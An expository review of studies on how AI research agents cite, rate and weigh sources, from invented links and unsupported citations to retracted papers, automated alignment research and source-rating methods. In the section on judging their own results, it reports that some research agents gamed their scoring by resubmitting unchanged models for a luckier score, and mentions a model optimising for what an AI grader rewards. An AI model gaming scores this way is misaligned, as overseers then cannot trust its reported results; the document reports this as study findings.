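Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten commercial systems. When a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the page as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. "Deep research" is the companies' name for their report-writing research agents. These are five of the ten systems, all from 2025 or earlier:

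| System | Links | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues report that the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The difference comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than the ordinary models did on average. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may once have existed.

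In a second test, three models answered 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, and 8.2% of the 168,021 links in the models' answers failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate varied most by field, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

Failing links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the models a link checker, the share of failing links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, most of which probably work. It helps only if the model acts on the results. The much smaller GPT-5-nano ran the checker but kept proposing links that had already failed.

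### Pages that don't support the sentence

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. Of these, 168 concerned debated issues and 135 came from experts. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and judged which of the listed sources supported each one. Two of the measures are:

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements

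citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

| Deep research agent | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The exact figures may be unreliable. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Three measures for GPT-5's agent are all 87.5%, and its unsupported share is exactly the remaining 12.5%, so there may be a copying error. GPT-5's judgments of support correlated with human judgments at only 0.62. About 15% of the sources were unreadable, often because of a paywall, so a statement supported only by one of those sources was probably counted as unsupported.

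Another audit, *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer unsupported claims. It introduced DeepHalluBench, 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause errors, and checked six agents' claims against the pages the agents had retrieved. It counted a claim as fabricated if nothing the agent retrieved supported it, and as misattributed if the cited page didn't support it but another retrieved page did. Fabrication ranged from 9.8% of claims for Perplexity to 15.1% for Grok. Misattribution ranged from 7.5% for OpenAI's agent to 21.4% for an open-source agent from Salesforce.

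For Perplexity, the two add up to 22%, whereas DeepTRACE found 97.5% of statements unsupported. The questions and probably the product versions differed, but harder questions should have raised the error rate. The definitions probably explain much of the gap. Zhan and colleagues include claims made during the research and accept support from pages the report doesn't cite. DeepTRACE counts only statements relevant to the question and accepts only sources the report lists.

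A cited page can also support a false claim. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) took 15 true claims with supporting citations and replaced more and more of them with false claims that were also supported by their citations. An existing citation score didn't change, but their own factuality score, which relies on a separate search for evidence, fell steadily.

They then scored three open-source agents out of 100. LangChain's agent, running on GPT-5, had the best citation score, at 15.9, but the worst factuality score, at 44.6. Smolagents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.8 for citations and 58.2 for factuality. The citation score depends on how many claims have citations as well as whether those citations are correct, so an agent whose citations were all correct would still score only about 5 if it cited sources for 2.5% of its claims.

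### What kinds of source agents choose

Fewer studies rate the sources themselves. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, collected 3,996 pages that 12 systems cited or returned for 100 questions. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures, three of which are shown here for some of the systems:

| System | Website's authority | Factual accuracy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
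| GPT-5 | 4.74 | 4.77 | 3.92 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 |
| Google Search, top five results | 4.23 | 4.22 | 3.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.08 | 4.22 | 4.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.99 | 4.13 | 3.63 |

GPT-5 cited websites that were noticeably more authoritative than Google's top results, while those cited by Claude and Gemini were slightly less authoritative. The smaller differences may not mean much. Jin and colleagues calibrated the scoring model on only 45 pages rated by two graduate students, and its authority scores differed from the students' by 0.41 on average. The overall ranking also counts page layout, which has no bearing on evidential quality. It puts a search tool from Gensee third, and one of the authors is affiliated with that company.

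GPT-5's good result may not hold for its successor. In the test by Rao and colleagues, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for the other models. The questions came from experts in academic and professional fields, where a forum is less likely to be the best source than it is for working around a software bug.

*ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, sorts cited pages into four tiers by where they come from. It also scores how recent they are:

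timeliness = e^(−α × age in days)

The constant α sets how quickly the score falls. Freshness matters for a share price, but a company's annual report for 2024 is still the best source on its 2024 revenue, even though the report's score falls every day.

### When the user states a priority

A user's request might also influence which sources an agent chooses. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, asked two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. Some prompts asked for special attention to growth, some to resilience, and some to neither. Each agent ran each prompt six times, for 36 runs in total. The agents used GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which are newer than most models in these audits.

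Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused on it. The Anthropic agent also changed its searches. On average, two of its runs shared 41% of their search words when they had the same prompt and 33% when they had different prompts. For the OpenAI agent, both figures were 43%. Neither agent's cited sources changed detectably with the priority, although six runs per prompt may be too few to reveal a small change.

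The agents differed much more from each other:

| | OpenAI agent | Anthropic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sources cited per report | 7 | 35 |
| Different sources cited across 18 runs | 21 | 391 |
| Average overlap in sources between two reports | 44% | 5% |

Nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings, accounted for 94% of the OpenAI agent's citations. Filings are strong evidence of past revenue but weaker evidence of future prospects, because a company has an interest in sounding optimistic. The Anthropic agent wrote its reports from search results alone, without opening any pages.

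The same priority could also lead to opposite answers. When the priority was growth, four OpenAI reports ranked Microsoft above Alphabet after allowing for risk or predictability, while two Anthropic reports ranked Alphabet first because it was growing faster. Better sources wouldn't settle that disagreement, because the agents used different criteria.

### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer stands behind the findings, so citing a retracted paper as support is usually a clear mistake. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 72B 88%.

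The same test produced only 28 false reports of a retraction among 34,070 sound articles. When one of these models reports that a paper has been retracted, that is therefore strong evidence, although the reasons it gives are often wrong. An answer that the paper hasn't been retracted means very little, because the models give the same answer for most retracted papers.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes two earlier tests of chatbots. In one, Thelwall and other researchers had ChatGPT-4o-mini write 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers, and none of the reports mentioned the problem. In the other, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

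It also proposes a score that would penalise research agents for this:

retraction score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations used as support)

An agent that cites 40 papers as support, one of them retracted, scores 0.975. Like Chi and colleagues' source precision, the score does not measure how much the conclusion depends on each source. But it is easy to calculate from public lists of retractions, and an agent could check the same lists before citing a paper.

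### Evidence found early or repeatedly

To help show whether agents passed over better evidence, Zhan and colleagues also tracked which retrieved passages supported the agents' claims. The agents used far fewer passages from later searches and tended to leave more relevant material from them unused, even when those searches returned more relevant pages. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Anchor Effect" and suggest that agents settle on their early findings too soon.

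That may be right, but a careful researcher would also use fewer new pages towards the end if those pages mostly repeated what she already knew. The relevance measure compares each page with the question, not with what the agent has already found, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

Zhan and colleagues also grouped similar passages into clusters. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones, and the gap was between 6 and 12 percentage points for every agent. The researchers conclude that agents prefer frequently repeated evidence, and they call this preference "Homogeneity Bias".

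However, a cluster counts as used if the agent used any of its passages, so a large cluster has more chances to count. If the large clusters had twice as many passages as the small ones and the agents picked passages at random, they would ignore 0.836², or about 70%, of the large clusters. They actually ignored more, 74.4%. The result therefore doesn't show that repetition made a passage more attractive. The experiments that duplicated invented records are better evidence of repetition bias.

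Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, looked for neglected contradictions in 100 reports from each of two agents. They found "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias" in 10 reports from Open Deep Research, which ran on GPT-5, and in 23 from Step Deep Research, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash. This label covers both ignoring conflicting sources and relying too much on early or prominent ones, so the counts don't separate the two. GPT-5 judged all the reports, including those from the agent that ran on it.

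Other errors were more common. Open Deep Research drifted from the task in 51 reports, and 80 reports by Step Deep Research included claims with little support in their sources.

### Evidence the agent never opened

An agent may also miss good evidence because it never opens the documents that contain it. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) tests this with a fixed pool of documents, each scored from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. The target is the average score of the whole pool. Suppose six of ten documents score 1 and four score −1, so the average is 0.2. An agent that opens four of the positive documents and one of the negative ones gets an average of 0.6, which makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is.

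This measures whether the agent opened a representative sample, which isn't quite the same as finding the best evidence. An agent that opened only the one excellent study in a pool of weak ones could be far from the average and still have chosen well.

DeepTRACE provides a cruder sign of missing evidence. Its debate questions come from a website that lists arguments on both sides, but 55% of answers from GPT-5's agent and 95% from Copilot's gave only one side. The questions' wording may partly explain this. One of the questions was why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, which a one-sided answer does address.

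### Does any benchmark follow the whole chain?

In their August 2026 survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues say that no benchmark checks every step from a claim to its citation, the supporting passage and the reliability of the source. They describe an audit, *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which found that agents' references often fail tests for working links, relevance and factual accuracy. The audit did not test whether the sources were reliable.

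The main audits cover these parts of the chain:

| Study | Page exists | Supports the sentence | Good source | Better evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zhan and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Partly, among retrieved pages |
| Jin and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ben Avraham and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, by website | Partly, by missing key facts |
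| Yu and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly, among retrieved pages |
| *Search Shapes Conclusions* | No | No | No | Partly, within a fixed pool |

DREAM, which came out six months before the survey, is the closest to a counterexample. It scores citation support, factual truth and the reputation of cited websites, but it scores them separately. A report could therefore get a good reputation score by citing good sources for background facts, even if it cites a forum post for its main conclusion.

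*DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) records the quality of sources and whether they agree, but does so for its reference answers. Gumus's later medical benchmark comes close because it compares an answer's wording with the certainty of the evidence, but it doesn't trace each sentence to its source. The survey's claim therefore still seems to hold, although most of the pieces now exist.

### Search engine, paywall or judgment

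Even a complete audit of citations couldn't show why an agent cited a poor source. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) points out that a score for the final report can't separate failed searches from faulty reasoning or wrong citations. If a report cites a forum post for the strike vote, the search engine may not have returned the official count, the agent may have been unable to open the page with the count, or it may have read both pages and chosen the forum.

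In the second test by Rao and colleagues, 6.6% to 17.0% of links, depending on the model, led to sites that blocked automated visits, mostly academic publishers. Nearly all of those pages opened in an ordinary browser. An agent that is blocked might cite a press release instead, or cite the paper after reading only the search engine's excerpt. Yu and colleagues found that similar blocks stopped one agent, MiroThinker-30B, in 392 of its 4,666 steps on a test of hard-to-find facts. The same agent relied on excerpts without opening the source in 17 of 100 tasks, and an agent built on GPT-5-mini did so in 20.

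An experiment can separate some of these causes. Jin and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3.2 with two search tools, once with reasoning and once without. The table shows the average authority of the websites it cited:

| DeepSeek V3.2 | Tavily search | Gensee search |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 4.25 | 4.46 |
| With reasoning | 4.66 | 4.39 |

Without reasoning, the model cited better websites when it had the better search tool. With reasoning, it did best with Tavily, which had ranked last of the 12 systems. In one laptop search, Tavily returned pages that covered only one of the user's requirements. The model accepted them without reasoning, but with reasoning it identified the missing requirements and searched again. The differences are small, but they suggest that source quality depends on both the search tool and the model's judgment. A similar experiment could give an agent the full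 text of paywalled articles to test whether its citations change.

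## Source weighing in automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend without causing harm. In automated alignment research, AI agents do some or all of the work, from reading earlier studies and proposing a method to running experiments and interpreting the results. Suppose an agent is trying to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. It has to decide which published result to build on, which proposal deserves computing time, and whether its own experiment worked. Citation audits would miss most mistakes in these decisions, because an agent can cite a paper accurately and still be wrong to build on it.

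### What the agents read

Much of the literature consists of preprints (papers posted online before peer review), reports by AI companies, and forum posts. Publication type is a weak indicator of quality, because a forum post may come with code and data, and a polished company report may rest on one run of the company's own model. Ranking by study design doesn't help much either, because most of these documents describe the same kind of experiment, in which researchers train or prompt a model and then score it.

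Criticism often appears outside formal review. In the comments on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggests a better way to test whether models have memorised the papers. An agent that saved only the post would miss the suggestion.

One study can also appear in several places. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge safety research proposals. It is online as a paper, a company blog post and a LessWrong post, which together count as one piece of evidence. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that carry out alignment research. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

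Chen and colleagues' system starts with a literature survey. Four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web and write an entry for each method they find, with a summary, the conditions under which it should help, and steps for reproducing it. In the paper's abridged example, the entry cites two preprints and a company's post. It rates the method's relevance as "high" but has no field for the strength of the evidence. The relevance filters in forecasting systems also rate relevance without rating the strength of the evidence.

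The research agents tended to follow the dominant literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from one 2023 paper. The study doesn't show whether they chose it because the evidence for it was good, because it was easy to run, or because many papers mention it.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human researchers in the literature they cited, but the papers a field cites aren't necessarily its best evidence.

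### Choosing between proposals

TASTE asks a model to pick which of two proposals an experienced safety researcher preferred, for 92 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the right answer.

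The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the right answer 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time.

A score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052, or about 5 percentage points

About 95% of guessers would therefore score between 40% and 60%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals and some appear in as many as ten pairs. Also, 60% is the best of 19 scores. If 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would reach 60% is roughly 40% to 50%.

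Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky. But both scores come from the same 92 pairs, and the 12-point rise could also be partly chance. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers, about 2.5 standard errors, is stronger evidence.

The other 18 models all scored within two standard errors of 50%, which is consistent with guessing. The lowest score was about 41%, and a score would have to fall below about 40% to suggest that a model's preferences are opposite to the researchers'.

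The answers treated as correct are opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time and information.

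The models' mistakes partly resemble relevance filtering. Baig and colleagues told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. But when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that they had focused on this anyway. Hiding the question improved accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 pairs, so the improvement amounts to about three pairs. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

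A larger test would give more precise results. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and labelled them with reviewers' soundness scores. Random guessing on that many yes-or-no judgments would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Neither benchmark tests source weighing directly. All the proposals in TASTE have the same author, so a model can't prefer one because of where it came from.

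### Testing ideas instead of judging them

Chen and colleagues' agents did much better on a different kind of task. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. They proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again.

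The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each one, the researchers calculated:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If training raises a model's honesty score from 0.6 to 0.7, it closes a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so it falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

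For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then ran Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the failure and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in nearly every case.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was.

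The winning entries for deception show that the agents' success depended little on careful use of sources. Both the human and agent entries trained the model to give its own honest answer under pressure. The human proposal cited the size of earlier effects, noted which had come from the same model, and avoided one training method because published experiments had found it could backfire. The agents' proposal scored higher, even though it listed relevant papers and described their methods without discussing how strong their results were.

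### When a measurable target makes up for poor judgment

If an agent can test ideas cheaply, it can afford to choose many bad ones. Suppose 10% of the papers a poor judge picks contain a method that works, compared with 30% for a good judge. If the tests always recognise a working method and the attempts are independent, these are the chances of finding at least one:

| Methods tested | Poor judge | Good judge |
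|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% |
| 30 | 96% | More than 99% |

The good judge has almost no advantage left with 30 tests, but judgment matters a great deal with three, which may be all a project has time for if each experiment takes weeks.

On two of the failures, the agents also switched from one standard training method to another once the second scored better. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't.

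*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar strength on eight AI research tasks, where a model designs experiments, another program runs them, and the model uses the results to plan the next ones. The best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to choose better questions.

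But testing can correct only the mistakes that the test detects. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). In a repeat with three jailbreak benchmarks, which test whether disguised requests can get a model to do something harmful, there was also almost no average improvement on tests the agents hadn't optimised.

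Many alignment questions have no such score. For example, researchers can't yet measure how a future model will behave once it is much more capable than its overseers. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research on these questions is dangerous because people may not notice the agent's errors.

Many research systems don't have an automatic test. In *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026) examined 139 public software projects related to research agents. To decide whether to accept a result, 48 use a conventional program, 33 use a language model, and 19 use a program with an optional language-model check. The other 39 have no acceptance step, although the collection includes libraries and reading lists, which don't need one. The first version of The AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers, included a check that compared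 its judge's scores with human ratings of 500 conference papers, but the next version dropped it.

### Judging their own results

An agent's own experiment is also a source, and a lucky result can mislead the agent. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Such resubmission resembles the selective reporting that reviewers use RoB 2 to check for in medical trials. One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods the study reports came from cheating.

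Honest agents can also read too much into their scores. On deception, the winning method scored 5.7 in the Petri audit and one from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, where lower is safer. Both figures have a margin of error of about 0.6, so moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top may not have improved behaviour. One of the worst methods had a slightly positive benchmark score, yet it made the model more deceptive in the audit than before training.

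An agent might also favour its own ideas and abandon a sound published method for a weaker one. Using another model as the judge may not solve the problem. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

### An illustration: grading the evidence for larger models

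GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down can also help a reader of alignment research. For example, a reader might ask whether methods that agents find on small models would reduce the same failures in the much larger models that companies deploy. Chen and colleagues tried one method per failure on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the improvements largely persisted. The ratings below are an illustration, not an official GRADE assessment.

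| Step | Judgment | Certainty after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | Controlled comparison of the same model with and without the training | High |
| Risk of bias | Not lowered: the researchers didn't use the audit to choose methods, although Claude models both proposed the methods and scored the audits | High |
| Inconsistency | Not lowered: results point the same way for nearly all failures | High |
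| Indirectness | Lowered two levels: the models had at most about 33 billion parameters, and the tests were benchmarks and staged conversations, not real use | Low |
| Imprecision | Not lowered, but borderline: only one larger model per failure | Low |
| Publication bias | Not lowered: the study reports all ten failures, though similar attempts elsewhere may have gone unpublished | Low |

Another rater might take off only one level for indirectness and arrive at moderate. The rating applies only to this outcome. The evidence that the methods preserve a model's other abilities is weaker even for the small models. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

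Chen and colleagues also have more direct evidence about a large model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This largely removes the concern about size, but the certainty would probably still be low. The result comes from one run on one model, and the risk of bias is higher because Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose the training data.

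### The untested link to source quality

None of these studies varied the quality of what an alignment agent reads and measured the effect on its research. The claim that better source weighing would improve alignment research is therefore an inference, mainly from experiments on forecasts and factual questions.

The closest evidence comes from a test in which Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey. Agents working on sycophancy closed 20.7% of the gap without the survey and 29.4% with it. Each figure comes from a single run, and removing the survey took away good and bad papers alike. Removing internet access made no detectable difference.

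Researchers could use the same system to check directly whether testing methods makes up for poor judgment of sources. They could add survey entries for methods known to fail, written as convincingly as the others, and tell the agents in half the runs which results other teams had replicated. They could also give some agents three attempts and others 150. If testing does make up for poor judgment, the replication information should help mainly the agents with three attempts.

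## Giving models source ratings and weighing rules

Developers can change how a model weighs its sources without retraining it. The simplest method is to give the model an instruction and leave all the weighing to it. Developers can also rate the documents, estimate how reliable each source is, or have a separate program combine the evidence. As the model decides less, the answer depends more on the people or systems that supply the ratings.

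### Instructions

In the tests with real news outlets, telling models to ignore an outlet's name mostly failed. Zhang and colleagues tried telling models what to consider instead. They ran their 500 invented scenarios on three Qwen models, with one of five additions just before the question:

- no added text
- irrelevant text, about as long as the ledger described below
- a paragraph restating the sources' track records, the quality of the evidence, which reports share an origin, and when the events happened
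- a ledger with the same facts, arranged by source
- the ledger plus a weighing rule

Under the rule, the model was to consider all of these factors, treat repeated reports of the same evidence as not independent, and not let the order of the text decide its answer. The rule did not favour either answer.

The table shows how many points the models' choices shifted when the two sources swapped track records:

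| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in a paragraph | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule added 39 points for one of the larger models and 47 for the other. Restating facts already in the scenario also helped, but arranging them in a ledger made no clear difference. Both models could name the better source nearly every time without help, so they lacked a reason to use that knowledge.

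The 9B model hardly responded to track records under any condition, but the rule did raise its response to reports with separate origins from 36 to 58 points.

The rule's warning about copies was less effective. Ideally, a model's choices would not shift when a second messenger passed on a record that the first had already reported. Qwen3.6-27B's choices shifted by 18.8 points with no added text and by 15.8 with the ledger and rule. For Qwen3.5-27B, the shifts were 7.8 and −3.6 points, respectively.

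Adding irrelevant text as a control cut the effect of paragraph order on Qwen3.5-27B from 42 points to 16. Without this control, a simple before-and-after test could have made a rule appear responsible for an improvement that any added text would have produced.

In this experiment, a program extracted the ledger's facts from scenarios the researchers had written, so the ledger was always right. For real news, someone would have to compile the track records and trace the origins. Nobody tested a ledger with mistakes in it, but a model that follows a correct ledger will probably follow an incorrect one too.

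The results may not carry over to other models either. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added only the exact number of correct reports for each source. The effect of swapping track records rose to about 22 points in the two larger models but stayed at zero in the newer Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6 Sol already fully followed track records without help.

### Turning down attention to low-rated text

Another option is to give the model a rating for each document. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of using such ratings in three models that are long out of date. Each trivia question came with four genuine Wikipedia passages and one fabricated article.

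CrAM acts on the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the text affects the processing of the rest. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and Llama 3 8B has 1,024. CrAM works in two stages:

1. Finding the heads that matter. On 100 practice questions, the researchers block one head at a time from attending to the fabricated article and measure how far the probability of the wrong answer falls. They select the heads with the largest falls.
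2. Reducing attention. In those heads, the program multiplies the attention to each document by a number between 0 and 1, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

The multiplier is:

(document's rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave exactly the right answer on one set of questions. One column uses perfect ratings, which are 10 for every genuine passage and 1 for every fabricated article. The other uses ratings GPT-3.5 gave the documents based on their text.

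| Method | Perfect ratings | GPT-3.5's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings not used | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Ratings written in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Low-rated documents removed | Not tested | 57.7% |
| CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% |

The model scored 64.3% with only the four genuine passages, so given perfect ratings, deleting the fabricated article would have worked as well as CrAM. CrAM does better when the ratings are imperfect, because it doesn't discard a genuine passage that GPT-3.5 rated too low. Writing the ratings in the prompt was less dependable. It helped Llama 3 8B, but on the same questions it lowered the older Llama 2 13B's score from 28.0% to 23.1%, even with perfect ratings.

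Replacing the perfect ratings with GPT-3.5's ratings lowered CrAM's performance by 0.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the model and the questions. The formula can also exaggerate small differences. If three documents are rated 8, 9 and 10 out of 10, their multipliers are 0, 0.5 and 1. The document rated 8 gets no attention from the selected heads, just like an obvious fake, although the other heads still process it. CrAM also requires access to the model's internal workings, so customers of a commercial model usually can't use it.

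### Ranking medical papers by strength of evidence

Ratings can also determine which documents reach the model at all. In medicine, the type of study provides a ready-made rating. *A Multi-Agent RAG Framework for Biomedical Literature Analysis* (2026) presents ET-RAG, which ranks passages by this formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.3 × evidence level + 0.2 × recency

Suppose a doctor asks whether a certain drug slows memory loss. The component scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1:

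| Paper | Similarity | Evidence level | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case report on the drug | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Pooled analysis of trials of the drug | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Pooled analysis of trials of a different drug | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

A search that ranked by similarity alone would put the case report first. ET-RAG correctly ranks the pooled analysis of the right drug above the case report, but the analysis of the wrong drug also ranks above it. Although similarity has the largest weight in the formula, it often isn't the factor that changes the score most. If all the returned passages have similarities between 0.7 and 0.9, similarity can change the score by only 0.1, while the evidence level can change it by up to 0.3.

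ET-RAG takes its evidence levels from GRADE, although GRADE doesn't rate single papers. A fixed score per paper works more like the evidence pyramid and doesn't distinguish a sound trial from a badly run one.

The test had 40 questions from ten papers on Alzheimer's disease. ET-RAG scored 0.86 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.70 for a system that ranked by similarity and 0.61 for one that put all the papers in the prompt. The all-papers system used a different model from the similarity system and also ran into usage limits, so its low score is weak evidence about ranking.

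The gap of 0.16 between the two ranking systems is large, but each of the four question types had only ten questions. On the single-choice questions, ET-RAG's lead of 0.90 to 0.80 amounts to one question. The questions also came from the papers, so a system could do well by finding the right passage, without having to choose between strong and weak evidence that disagreed. The paper calls the study a pilot and recommends tests in other fields and against stronger search systems.

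*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate rating. An article gets 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then answers three questions about how rigorous the study was. Another step, similar to GRADE's check for indirectness, compares the study's patients, treatment and outcomes with the patient in the question. The final score is the reliability score squared, multiplied by how well the study fits the patient.

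The table shows accuracy on 5,000 medical exam questions for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

| Model size (parameters) | No articles | Articles ranked by the model itself | META-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.1% | 28.5% | 30.8% |
| 7 billion | 50.6% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 14 billion | 58.4% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 62.1% | 60.2% | 64.3% |

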